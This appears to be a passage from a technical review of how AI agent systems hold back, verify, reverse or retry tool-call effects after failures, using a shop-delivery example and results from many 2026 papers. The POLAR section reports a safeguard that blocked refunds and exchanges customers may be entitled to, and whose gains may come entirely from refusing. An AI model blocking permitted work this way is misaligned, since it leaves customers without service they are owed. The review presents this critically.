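Atomix did far better than most of the alternatives, which included locking records, reversing effects after a failure and using no protection. But it statistically tied with checkpoint replay, which restores the agent's saved state and runs the calls again, at 17 tasks to 16. A longer comparison at the lower fault rate, with 114 runs for each method, was also a statistical tie, at 58.8% to 53.5%. The samples are small enough that Atomix scored higher with some faults than with none. The researchers also wrote their own version of each alternative and built them into one test program, so the table doesn't rank commercial products.

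Lost acknowledgements, which are failures that come after the effect but before the reply, explain much of the gap between Atomix and the six weaker methods. When the researchers injected only these failures, at a rate of 10%, Atomix succeeded in 63% of tasks and the other six in 20% to 43%. When they injected only duplicate deliveries, the setup with no protection scored highest, at 73%.

Checkpoint replay probably did well because τ-bench's actions change records in a simulated shop, and the adapters could replay them. An email is different because it can't be unsent. In another experiment, the agent's work included sending a real message to a test server, and the researchers then made the transaction abort for one of five reasons, such as a tool failure or out-of-date information. Atomix sent none of the 500 messages it should have held back (the upper end of the 95% interval is 0.74%).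 Checkpoint replay sent 200 of them, and a method that relied on compensation sent 400. Every method delivered all 500 messages in a matching set of valid transactions, so Atomix wasn't simply blocking everything.

Two older methods also sent no invalid messages, once the researchers had written special handling for the email tool. One reserves an action and then confirms or cancels it. The other combines locks, a log and rollback. The experiment is therefore better evidence for holding messages back in general than for Atomix. The older methods took about 50 and 30 lines of code per tool, respectively, compared with 17 for an Atomix adapter.

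Atomix and checkpoint replay no longer tied when the researchers combined the difficulties. Four agents competed over two orders, and each had to finish by sending a confirmation that it could not take back. With a 30% fault rate, 65% of Atomix runs were free of conflicts, duplicates and stray confirmations, compared with 25% for checkpoint replay. Three other methods came within three percentage points of Atomix, but each had a drawback, such as making agents wait for one another.

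### Checking the whole task before release

Atomix controls when an effect is released, but it does not check whether the agent should be sending it. The researchers gave it 22 transactions with unacceptable content, and it committed all 22. It committed none after they added their own check to the commit step.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built entirely around such a check. In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that happen to contain a secret access key, summarises them, writes a note and prepares a Slack message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable alone, but the key may pass from the logs through the summary into the message, and a program that inspects one call at a time can easily miss this.

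Cordon keeps the results of a task private until the end. Changes to files go into *shadow state*, a separate view in which the agent can see its own edits but nobody else can. Messages and other outward actions go into an *outbox*, which stores the destination, the content and an idempotency key for each. Cordon also records which results the agent used to produce which later ones. It then examines the task as a whole and applies this rule:

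*commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)*

A task may commit only if all its outward effects are still in the outbox, Cordon can still undo its local writes and deletions, and the task matches the user's intent, stays within the agent's authority and follows the system's policy. Cordon applies the intent, authority and policy in force when it checks, so if someone withdraws a permission halfway through the task, that permission no longer counts.

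After a crash, Cordon's recovery depends on the last stage it recorded. If it has no record of any command running, it aborts. If some commands had run, it requests a manual review because it cannot prove how far they got. If the crash came during the check, it repeats the check. If it had already approved the task, it compares the files with a saved list of intended changes and either completes the changes or rolls them back. Messages waiting in the outbox stay there. Cordon resends a message only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

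Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, made by combining nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk. An unprotected agent let the harmful effect through in all 45. The existing defences, including sandboxes, output filters and checks on individual calls, stopped 14 before commit, missed 26 and detected five only afterwards. Cordon stopped all 45 before commit. The researchers designed the workflows around risks that build up over several steps, where Cordon should do best, so the result doesn't show how often real agents would need it.

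The 45 workflows are also about harmful actions and contain no lost replies. A smaller experiment comes closer to testing recovery. In 15 trials, a scripted agent damaged its working files, and each time Cordon undid the damage and let the task continue. Restoring the files with Git, the standard version-control tool, left a median of 73 differences, and the task could not continue in any trial. When Git's command for deleting stray files was also used, the task could continue in 12 of the 15 trials. All the damage was local, though, and local damage is the easiest to undo.

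Besides checking policy, a system can compare what a call changed with what the application approved, as EffectMatch does in *Beyond Approved Actions*. In the paper's example, an agent marks invoice 4711 as paid, and an automatic database rule adds a notification that nobody requested. The call still reports success. EffectMatch runs the call inside an open database transaction, finds two changes where the application approved one, and cancels both. In tests on 206 business tasks, each run three times, it kept all 618 correct runs and committed none of the faulty ones, in which the researchers had dropped or duplicated a write. The comparison needs a known correct result, which for these tasks came from an earlier successful run. A shop handling a new complaint wouldn't have such a run.

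In *Agentic Transaction*, Sun, Wang and Li (2026) test instead whether the agent has good evidence for what it is doing. Their agent analyses data in short cycles of exploring, executing and checking. A small second model estimates how probable the agent's code is, once with the evidence from the exploration and once without. If the evidence hardly raises the probability, the agent was probably guessing, and it has to try again. Only work that passes goes into the agent's memory and files. On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, this agent scored 74.6%, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code running the same model.

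In one group of those tasks, letting failed attempts stay in the agent's memory and files lowered the score from 90.0% to 78.3%. So holding results back seems to help the agent's later reasoning as well as protecting the outside world. But these tasks involved no emails or payments, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method works for effects that leave the system.

### When the agent needs a real answer

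One difficulty with a queue is that an agent often needs the real reply before it can plan its next step. At step 8 of the delivery run, the agent has to send the customer a tracking number, but it won't have one if the courier request is still in the queue.

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds back suspicious actions by agents, and sorts effects by how hard they are to delay. A change to a file can be made in a private copy. A request that only reports success can wait while the agent continues with a stand-in reply. But if the agent needs the actual result, a person or program has to decide whether to allow the request before it goes out. The system also has to settle a waiting request before releasing anything based on the stand-in reply, so it would not send an email containing an invented tracking number.

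Working from stand-ins has drawbacks even when this sorting is right. In tests on open-ended tasks, with an attacker trying to mislead the agent, tasks that continued past one held effect succeeded at 90% of their usual rate, and those that continued past two or more succeeded at 62% of it. If the harness later cancels a held effect, the agent's memory still contains the stand-in reply, so the harness must tell the agent that the action never happened.

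Atomix holds back as few effects as possible. Bookings run at once, because the harness can cancel them later, and return the provider's real confirmation. Emails wait, and they seldom return anything the agent needs. The courier booking can also run at once if the company allows cancellations. Mohammadi and colleagues accept the drawback that outsiders see a booking before the transaction has committed. A warehouse worker may already be packing the parcel when the cancellation arrives. Cordon generally holds outward actions in its outbox, which avoids this problem but leads to the missing-reply problem more often.

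Neither approach works well for an irreversible action whose result the agent needs, such as buying a non-refundable ticket to learn the seat number. Guessing the result and continuing doesn't solve the problem either. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026), which studies when agents should start a step on a guessed input, rules this out for calls that immediately send an email or charge a card, however much time the guess might save. The harness has to decide whether to allow such a call before sending it, in some cases by asking a person to approve it.

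### Wrong labels

A queue protects only the calls that enter it. If a developer labels the email tool as reversible, Atomix sends the email at once. Mohammadi and colleagues made this mistake on purpose in the email experiment, and 300 of the 500 invalid messages went out. In a separate set of 200 trials, other errors in the adapters had different consequences:

| Error in the adapter | Result in 200 trials |
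|---|---|
| It lists too many records | no harm, but agents can wait for one another needlessly |
| It lists too few records | 66 conflicts between agents |
| It gives the wrong effect class | 17 irreversible effects leaked |
| It has no way to reverse an effect | 35 effects left behind, with an alert |

The researchers treat correct labels as essential to safety but leave the labeling to the developer. Their tests catch one kind of mistake, in which two names refer to the same record, and they plan tools to find others. This is limited help, because a company with dozens of tools has dozens of labels to get right, and a provider can change how a tool behaves without telling anyone.

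Other systems depend less on labels. Cordon refuses a tool that can't describe its effects, or records that the tool acted outside its protection. EffectMatch observes the changes themselves and won't start a protected operation if it finds a route to permanent changes that it can neither watch nor block. It can check changes before they take effect only where it controls the final commit, as with the shop's own database. For a remote courier company, it can restrict the request beforehand but must examine the outcome afterwards, when it can't be rolled back.

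### When several effects have to leave together

Suppose a transaction holds two irreversible calls, the email and a booking with a courier that accepts no cancellations. At commit, Atomix releases them one after the other. If the email goes out and the courier's system then stays down, the customer has again been promised a parcel that no courier is booked to deliver. Holding the calls makes this less likely, because failures earlier in the task can no longer cause it, but one call can still succeed and the other fail.

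Mohammadi and colleagues accept this limit. Two effects can be atomic, meaning that both happen or neither does, only if the services let a caller reserve an action first and confirm it later. Ordinary mail servers and most web services don't offer this. Atomix retries a failed release a few times, then stops and records which effects went out and which failed.

The order of release therefore matters. Atomix releases effects in the order the agent made the calls, so in the delivery run it would send the email first. The shop would do better to have the agent book the courier before it writes the email. If the booking then failed, the customer would get no message instead of a false one.

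### How far the prototypes go

Atomix is about 2,000 lines of Python running in a single process, and its guarantees depend on the harness moving the frontiers correctly. When the researchers moved them too early, all 200 test transactions committed out of order. When they never moved them, all 200 waited indefinitely. A hung agent can delay every later transaction on the same order until a time limit expires, so a shop using this approach would have to watch for emails that are never sent.

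Cordon is larger, at roughly 14,400 lines, but it copies the working files before each command and would need different storage to serve many machines. Neither paper reports use by a real business. Mohammadi and colleagues reply that they make no claims about running on several machines, and they sketch a design for doing so that uses a shared store for the frontiers and a log of effects copied to several computers.

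They also point to a simpler, related technique that engineers already use, the *transactional outbox*. An application writes an outgoing message into its own database, in the same transaction as its other changes, and a separate process sends the message later. If the shop kept its stock records and outgoing mail in one database, it could hold the email at step 6 this way without the research software. The sending process would still need a key that the mail provider recognises, in case it crashes after sending the email but before recording that it was sent.

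## The case for letting effects happen and reversing them afterwards

Holding effects back can leave an agent without the replies it needs to plan its next step. Other researchers assume that an agent has to act to make progress, so their systems let each step take effect at once and compensate for it if the task later fails. Atomix also compensates when it aborts a transaction, but these systems depend on compensation. Where no compensation exists, they try to limit the damage an agent can do.

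### Sagas

The idea comes from database research. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) is about transactions that last for hours or days. A database usually locks the records a transaction touches until it commits, so one long transaction can keep many short ones waiting. In the paper's example, a customer books seats on several flights and pauses after each one. Other people should be able to book the first flight in the meantime. But if the system crashes after reserving three of five seats, the customer doesn't want to keep only those three.

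Their solution is to split the long transaction into short ones, *T₁* to *Tₙ*, which each commit separately. For each step *Tᵢ* that might need reversing, the programmer also writes a compensating transaction *Cᵢ*. The whole sequence is a saga, and the system guarantees one of two outcomes:

*T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ*

or

*T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁*, for some *j* from 0 to *n* − 1.

Either every step happens, or the system reverses the completed steps, starting with the latest because later steps often depend on earlier ones.

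A compensation can't simply put the old data back. Suppose the warehouse has 10 free items. The agent reserves one, leaving 9, and another customer buys one, leaving 8. Writing "10" back into the database would erase the other customer's purchase. The compensation has to add one to the current count, giving 9. Garcia-Molina and Salem make the same point about the number of seats on a flight.

After a failure, a saga can recover in either direction. In *backward recovery*, the system runs the compensations. In *forward recovery*, it carries out the missing steps, which requires a save-point, similar to an agent's checkpoint. A system can also combine the two, as in this sequence from the paper:

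*T₁, T₂, C₂, T₂, T₃, T₄, T₅, C₅, C₄, T₄, T₅, T₆*

The program had a save-point after *T₁* and crashed after *T₂*, so the system reversed *T₂* and ran it again. After another crash, it reversed *T₅* and *T₄* and continued from there.

Some tasks never need to undo completed steps. For example, a bank calculating interest on all its accounts can always continue with the remaining ones after a failure. Other tasks include a step that has no compensation, which engineers often call the pivot. After the pivot, a run can only go forward, so the system should be able to retry every later step until it succeeds. Steps that are likely to fail permanently belong before the pivot.

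### Reversing the failed delivery

Suppose no courier will take the parcel, and the shop wants to back out of the task. Working backwards from step 7, it has these options:

| Step | Possible compensation | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 7. Book a courier (outcome unknown) | cancel the booking, if there is one | perhaps a fee |
| 6. Email the customer | send a correction | two messages and a disappointed customer |
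| 5. Reserve replacement stock | release the item | any sale lost while the item was on hold |
| 4. Refund 120 dollars | charge the customer again | probably a dispute |
| 3. Open a ticket | close it with a note | a record at the help desk |

The stock and the ticket are easy to deal with. The refund is harder, partly because charging a card again usually requires the customer's permission. The original parcel also never arrived, so if the shop can't send a replacement, the customer should keep the money. The best recovery therefore releases the stock, corrects the email, leaves the refund alone and closes the ticket, which treats the customer better than reversing every step would.

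The email is the pivot in this run, and the agent sent it before trying the courier booking, which could still fail.

The courier request also breaks an assumption behind sagas. Each step of Garcia-Molina and Salem's saga is a database transaction, so a failed step changes nothing and the reversal can begin with the step before it. But a tool call that times out, as the courier request did, may still have taken effect. To cancel the booking, the shop probably needs a booking number, which would have been in the reply that never arrived.

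### Where the compensations come from

The programmer of a saga knows the steps in advance and can write a compensation for each. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the harness has to find compensations for whatever the agent did.

An early proposal was to have the model write the steps that reverse its actions. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that people find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check a model's code before it runs. They accept that some work, such as an audit report, may call for checking the process instead.

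When a user wants to reverse an action, Patil and colleagues' prototype looks for the matching undo action in a table. If it finds none, a model writes one, and the system records whether it worked. They admit that this gives no guarantees, but they aim to let the model "be wrong at most once". For files and databases, the prototype can try the undo action on a small copy first. Developers who need more certainty can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions in it.

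Even one mistake may be too many if the action moves money. A compensation that worked for one call may also be wrong for another. For example, deleting messages reverses sending them, but the number to delete depends on the call. For actions that can't really be reversed, such as sending an email, GoEX limits the agent's access. A user might let the agent read mail but not send it. The paper describes a design and reports no measurements of how well it works.

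*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) instead prepares the compensations during planning. In its travel example, a model drafts an itinerary, the user approves it, and the system pairs every booking with a cancellation. The system also records which steps depend on which, and under what conditions. If a booking fails, it uses this record to decide what to cancel and then replans only that part of the trip. In the delivery run, such a record could link the email and the courier booking to each other but not to the refund.

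Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four planning problems. In one, a family has to collect relatives and cook Thanksgiving dinner by six o'clock, but one flight lands three hours late. Working alone, Claude 3.7 produced a new schedule that left the oven unattended and put dinner half an hour late, among other errors. SagaLLM went back to the last saved plan and used two small agents to track the travel and cooking constraints. This tested replanning, but SagaLLM cancelled only entries in a schedule, so the result doesn't show whether it can reverse bookings at real companies.

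Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, argue that reversal shouldn't depend on a model's reasoning, because the model may invent details. Their software logs every tool call. When a call fails, it follows a fixed procedure:

1. If the error looks temporary, it retries the call.
2. If that fails, it asks a model to suggest another tool.
3. If that fails too, it goes through the log backwards and runs a compensation for each completed call.
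4. It tells the agent what it has reversed, so the agent can plan from the new situation.

RAC looks for compensations in the developer's settings and the tools' descriptions. For example, a flight-booking tool's description might name "cancel_flight" as its reversal. RAC queries a model only if neither source provides one. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) also proposes a standard way to declare whether a tool call is reversible. It notes that under the Model Context Protocol, the standard RAC uses for tool descriptions, clients should not trust such declarations unless they trust the source.

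The procedure has two weaknesses that matter in the delivery run. After a call times out, it retries the call or switches tools without checking whether the call took effect, so it could book two couriers. And if RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. It would release the stock but do nothing about the email, and it wouldn't raise an error.

Perera and colleagues reply that no compensation system can help with an effect that has no compensation. Raising an error for every such tool would also block harmless ones, such as a command that prints text. They suggest that users could decide which tools need a warning, but leave this for future work.

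### How well automatic compensation works

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with a plain LangGraph agent, the same agent with instructions on how to recover, and a version of SagaLLM that they had to repair before it would run. On the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to the benchmark used in the Atomix tests, RAC and SagaLLM both succeeded at least 97% of the time. The plain agent succeeded between 45% and 90% of the time, depending on the subject. An agent could succeed by handing the customer over to a person, so these figures are weak evidence about compensation.

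The researchers also wrote three tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention. Each system had three attempts, using Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Task | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs when machines fail briefly | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Schedule jobs when machines fail for good | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Book three flights when the third booking always fails | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

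The flight task is the clearest test, because the agent has to cancel two completed bookings. RAC did best, but it recorded 15 compensations where two would have been enough. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every system, including RAC, failed all three attempts. The researchers attribute results like this to hallucination. Three attempts are too few to rank the systems, but they do show that RAC's fixed procedure doesn't make reversal reliable by itself.

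A system can also run far more compensations than it needs. With its limits removed, SagaLLM went through ten rounds of replanning in the task with permanent machine failures and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. In a simulation, this wastes only computing time. With real companies, each compensation could be a cancellation request, possibly with a fee.

### Undoing a failed attempt in order to try again

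Being able to reverse an action also lets an agent experiment. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a group of agents that repair faults in cloud computing services. One agent detects a fault, another diagnoses it, and a third attempts a repair of up to 20 commands. If the repair makes things worse, an undo agent reverses it. STRATUS measures the severity of a state *s* as

*μ(s) = w₁|A| + w₂|V| + w₃|L|*

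where *|A|* is the number of active alerts, *|V|* the number of broken service agreements and *|L|* the number of unhealthy machines. The weights *w* are positive numbers. A repair commits only if the severity afterwards is no higher than before. In one example, installing a faulty version of a program raises it from 15 to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

Chen and colleagues prove that the severity after each attempt never exceeds its starting value. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undo restores the earlier state exactly. To come close to exact undo, STRATUS rejects commands it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can. For instance, it moves a file to a backup instead of deleting it. It keeps a stack of changes with the earlier state of each affected resource and undoes the most recent change first.

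This suits cloud platforms because many of them can restore a resource to a recorded state on request. The researchers acknowledge that perfect undo is still difficult when a change involves an application's own data or outside services. The guarantee also applies only between attempts, so users of the cloud service may notice the trouble while the severity is at 30.

To measure the benefit of undo, the researchers removed it and ran the system on 13 repair problems with GPT-4o:

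| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 of 13 |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 of 13 |

Retrying hardly helped unless the agent could first undo the failed attempt. The sample is small, but the difference is large and supports the view that reversible actions help an agent make progress. A second benchmark is less convincing. STRATUS solved half of the benchmark's 18 problems, but in eight cases it took advantage of the artificial fault disappearing when a component was restarted. The researchers note that this may not work in practice.

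### Finding a way back before acting

STRATUS can refuse irreversible commands because its designers know the cloud platform well. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a more general check. An expert lists how each tool can be reversed, and before the agent makes a change, POLAR searches the list for a sequence of reversing steps. It scores each step according to its type:

| How the action can be reversed | Score |
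|---|---|
| An exact inverse exists | *w* |
| An inverse exists if some condition holds | *w* if it holds, otherwise 0 |
| A compensation exists but involves a loss, such as a fee | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| The action uses something up permanently | 0 |
| The action has an effect outside the system | 0 |

The weight *w*, which is at most 1, reflects the expert's confidence in the entry. The score of a sequence *π* is that of its weakest step *u*:

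*φ(π) = min φ(u)*, taken over every *u* in *π*.

POLAR blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. Suppose the expert scores releasing stock at 1. Cancelling a courier has a weight of 1 and a loss of 0.1 for the fee, so it scores 0.9. The email scores 0. If the agent proposed all three actions together, the combined score would be min(1, 0.9, 0) = 0, and POLAR would block them.

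Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on three kinds of τ²-bench task. The average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task. Four of the weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on airline tasks. On retail tasks, the average reward for the open model GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213, and POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges that customers may be entitled to.

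POLAR's gains may come entirely from refusing to act, rather than from finding ways to reverse actions. In a further test on airline tasks, a version that had almost no reversals to choose from, and so blocked nearly every change, gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The researchers say they have not yet tested whether POLAR beats a simple blocker, and they never carried out the reversals it found. POLAR does give a reason for every refusal, which a person can check. The researchers also built a version that asks the user for confirmation instead of blocking, but they have no reliable comparison for it.

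### Why compensation is not a rollback

Unlike a rollback, compensation happens after others can already see the effect. According to *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, a 1990 database paper, compensation guarantees only a consistent state, which may differ from the one that would have existed if the original transaction had never happened. By design, it leaves in place what other transactions have done in the meantime. If a shopper sees that the last item is on hold and buys one elsewhere, releasing the hold won't recover the sale.

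Garcia-Molina and Salem considered this acceptable for many tasks because offices already work this way, processing purchase orders without locking the warehouse. For agents, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends judging an undo by its consequences instead of by whether the command ran. Restoring a local file doesn't withdraw a software release, and cancelling a tool call doesn't remove data that someone has copied. The paper argues that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it should need beforehand.

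Reversal can also cost money. Chang and Geng's travel example includes cancelling flights "with applicable fees", so an agent that repeatedly books and cancels flights to find a good itinerary could spend part of the budget on fees alone.

A compensation is itself a tool call, so it can fail or have an unknown outcome. Garcia-Molina and Salem don't allow a compensating transaction to abort, which is reasonable inside one database but impossible to enforce on an outside service such as a courier company. In RAC's published procedure, a failed compensation ends the rollback and leaves any earlier steps unreversed, though the user receives an error.

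The harness may also run a compensation twice, for example if it crashes before recording the first attempt. Zof AI's *Rollback-First Remediation*, a software vendor's guide, warns developers to make undo actions safe to repeat. If the compensation for the stock reservation is "add one to the free items", running it twice makes the stock count one too high. "Cancel the reservation for order 5512" is safe to repeat. Compensations therefore need idempotency keys and log entries, just as the actions they reverse do.

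Finally, a model may choose the wrong compensation or give it the wrong details. Perera and colleagues respond that developers can specify the pairs in advance. They tested this on the two machine-scheduling tasks above, but not on the flight task. RAC also solved the scheduling tasks when a model chose the pairs, so it is unclear how much specifying them helps in harder cases.

### Separating skill at the task from skill at recovery

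When an agent fails after a fault, it may be bad at recovering, or it may have been unable to do the task in the first place. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, separate these by running each task twice from the same random seed, once normally and once with a fault. For the *i*th pair, *Cᵢ* is 1 if the normal run succeeds and *Fᵢ* is 1 if the run with the fault succeeds. Otherwise they are 0. The recovery rate is then

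*Σ CᵢFᵢ / Σ Cᵢ*.

If an agent succeeds normally in 80 pairs and also survives the fault in 40 of those, its recovery rate is 50%.

The main test used two small Llama models and 12 tasks, such as renewing a subscription or changing a database. Each faulty run had one lost acknowledgement. Over 2,880 pairs, the agents succeeded in 83.54% of normal runs, but their recovery rate was 46.72%. Two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did about as well in normal runs, at 79.20%. When the harness simply retried failed calls, the newer models' recovery rate was 21.48%, about half that of the small models.

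Idempotency keys raised the newer models' rate to only 33.20% because most of the simulated services ignored them. The rate rose to 97.24% when the researchers made every service recognise the keys.

Recovery also depended heavily on when the fault occurred. On four tasks that involve several changes, the newer models had these recovery rates:

| Method | Fault before any change | Fault partway through | Change complete, reply lost |
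|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77.17% | 0% | 43.13% |
| Retry with idempotency keys | 77.42% | 0% | 45.98% |
| Check the service, then retry | 76.92% | 25.89% | 75.00% |

A reversing action seems most useful when a fault occurs partway through a change, because repeating the call can't repair a half-finished state. Checking first helped in only one of the four tasks. In another, a leftover lock file made Git reject every further command, and the agent had no permitted way to remove it. Sah and colleagues conclude that seeing the problem isn't enough if the agent has no suitable repair action.

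Despite its name, UndoBench doesn't test compensation. The researchers left out sagas because their agents had no reversing actions prepared, and they list faults during compensation as a category but didn't test any. They tested their own recovery system, EvoUndo, without its reversing actions. In the main test, EvoUndo's recovery rate was 43.89%, compared with 42.77% for simple retries.

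## The case for letting the agent investigate and decide

Someone has to prepare idempotency keys, effect labels and compensations before a run fails, and some developers would rather rely on the model to recover. After a crash, a careful engineer would check the help desk, the payment list and the sent folder, work out what had already happened, and continue from there. A capable agent could do the same, since it already has access to most of those systems.

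In a common design, the model proposes an action and conventional code validates it and carries it out. TinyFish, a software vendor, argues in its newsletter *retries were built for a deterministic world* that this design restricts the ability that made agents attractive, which is "to handle situations nobody pre-specified". TinyFish also acknowledges that removing the code is risky, because a retried agent reasons afresh and can add new side effects to the old ones. The agent therefore has to find out what happened before it acts.

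### What the agent can find out

Suppose the shop resumes the delivery run from the checkpoint after step 5, but tells the agent that the last process crashed and asks it to look around first. The agent might find this:

| Where it looks | What it finds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Help desk | one open ticket for order 5512 | leaves it alone |
| Payment list | one refund of 120 dollars | leaves it alone |
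| Warehouse system | one item on hold | leaves it alone |
| Sent folder | an email promising a replacement | does not send another |
| Courier account | perhaps a booking | has to decide |

The checkpoint does not include the email, but the agent can find it in the sent folder. The agent can also read the delivery date in the email and look for a courier service that can meet it.

Fixed rules cover only the services and failures that a programmer thought of. If the courier has no way to look up bookings, an agent could search the shop's inbox for a confirmation or check whether the courier has charged the shop's account. A programmer could write either check in advance, but would have to foresee the need for it.

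One of Li's simulated runs illustrates this flexibility. GPT-6 Astra had to announce a software release on two social networks, and its LinkedIn post timed out. The model published the other post, listed recent LinkedIn posts, and then asked the on-call operator instead of guessing. The announcement appeared on LinkedIn only once. Li chose this run as an example, so it doesn't show how often models behave this well.

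### Verify before retry

Engineers call the basic procedure *verify-before-retry*. An agent can follow it, or a programmer can build it into the harness:

1. Detect an ambiguous error. A timeout is ambiguous, but a reply such as "invalid postcode" is a definite refusal.
2. Wait briefly, then run a read-back, which is a query to the outside service to see whether the earlier call took effect.
3. If the effect is present, skip the call and record the result.
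4. If the effect is absent, repeat the call, using the original idempotency key if the service accepts one.
5. If the read-back can show neither, wait longer and look again. After a set number of attempts, stop and report that the outcome is unknown.

*OpenAgenet* (2026), a protocol for networks of agents, includes a similar rule. If a request that may have changed something times out, the client should first query the service with the original request's identifier. It should not automatically retry a request that the service has rejected for a bad parameter or missing authorisation.

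The read-back needs a precise definition of success. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, define it as a condition *C* on the state *S′* of the outside world after the call. *C(S′)* is 1 if every expected effect is in place and 0 otherwise. For the courier request at step 7, it could be

*C(S′)* = [a booking exists] ∧ [it is for order 5512] ∧ [the address is right] ∧ [it has a collection date].

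A check for the first part alone could accept a booking for another customer or one that the courier company had only half created. With the full condition, the possible answers lead to different actions:

| What the read-back returns | Conclusion | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| A complete booking for order 5512 | present | save the booking number and go on to step 8 |
| No booking, and confirmation that the first request has ended without effect | absent | book again |
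| No booking, in a list that updates once an hour | unknown | wait and look again |
| An error from the lookup service | unknown | look again, then ask a person |
| A booking with no collection date | incomplete | add the date, if the company allows it |

The second row requires more than an empty list because, as Li proves, checking can fail while the original request is still in progress.

The last row goes beyond the procedure Mansoor and colleagues published. Their condition is false for a half-finished booking, so their algorithm would repeat the whole call. If the courier company ignores keys, that might create a second booking. An agent that reads the record can see that only the date is missing. Their algorithm also ends after the last permitted repeat without reading the reply, so a working version needs one more check after that repeat.

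Sometimes even the best available source does not yet show the outcome. *FinalityBench* (2026) contains 45 pairs of payment cases. Within each pair, four systems show the same records for both payments, and the authoritative checks return "unknown". One payment will later go through, and the other will fail permanently. An agent cannot tell from those records which is which, however well it reasons. Waiting may be the best first move in both cases, which is why the procedure needs its fifth step.

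### A test of the procedure

Mansoor and colleagues built verify-before-retry into a wrapper, a layer of code around each tool call. They tested it on two simulated tasks using only Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, inexpensive Google model. The first task was to create a customer record, activate it and send one welcome message. The second was to update an invoice row, create a matching record and mark that record as complete.

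The researchers injected four kinds of fault at three levels:

| Fault | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout after the request has gone out | 5% | 20% | 35% |
| A completed change that stays invisible for a while | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| A change that is only partly completed | 3% | 10% | 15% |
| A conflict with someone else's change | 2% | 5% | 10% |

They ran 25 trials for each combination of task, fault level and method, or 300 in total:

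| Task and fault level | Success without wrapper | Success with wrapper | Duplicates without wrapper | Duplicates with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

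On the invoice task, the agent without the wrapper nearly always reached the right final state, but at the high fault level it repeated an action in three-quarters of its runs. A test that checked only the final state would not have detected the repeated actions.

The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the agent without the wrapper was told to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. Without those instructions, it might have checked anyway. Two of the six reductions in duplicates, those for the customer task at low and medium fault levels, narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.0502 and 0.0622).

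A separate test on the customer task, at the medium fault level, compared three methods. Retrying without checking succeeded about 58% of the time and created duplicates in 42% of runs. Checking and then retrying if necessary succeeded 72% of the time, with duplicates in 28% of runs. Checking but never retrying did best, with 80% success and 20% duplicates. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the check. A retry can repair a real failure, but it can also fail or create a duplicate.

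The wrapper still left duplicates in 16% to 20% of runs at the two higher fault levels. The researchers acknowledge that it cannot prevent every failure when the read-back returns old information. The model may also have caused some duplicates by repeating calls. The wrapper keeps the same key for its own retry, but it computes keys partly from the time, so a call the model repeats later may get a different key.

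These results are stronger evidence for the procedure than for the agent's judgement. Mansoor and colleagues wrote the checks for each task by hand, and the wrapper resolved ambiguous outcomes without showing them to the model. An agent that investigates on its own has to notice that an outcome is uncertain, choose a suitable query and interpret the answer.

### Whether models check without a reminder

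*Did It Happen?* (Shengyao Sun, 2026) tested how models react to a timeout, using 81 templates for software-engineering tasks. Each case had two versions in which the agent received the same timeout, but the service had carried out the request in only one of them. A blind retry was right only when the request had not been carried out.

Li reports that the five models in Sun's test retried blindly about half the time unless Sun gave them a status query or a stable idempotency key. The figure thus seems to describe models that lacked a good way to check, so it is better evidence that models will risk a blind retry than that they will skip an available check.

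*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave models a way to check whether an operation had taken effect. It tested 15 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 12 tasks that change something, such as issuing a refund or booking a train. The first attempt at the key operation returned a status such as "submitted" or "pending", with a message that the result was not yet confirmed. Each task had two versions, one in which the operation had taken effect and one in which it had not. The agent could find out which by, for example, reading the order's refunds or listing the traveller's bookings.

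| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reply | 70 of 180 (39%) |
| Ambiguous reply, operation took effect | 67 of 180 (37%) |
| Ambiguous reply, operation did not take effect | 14 of 180 (8%) |

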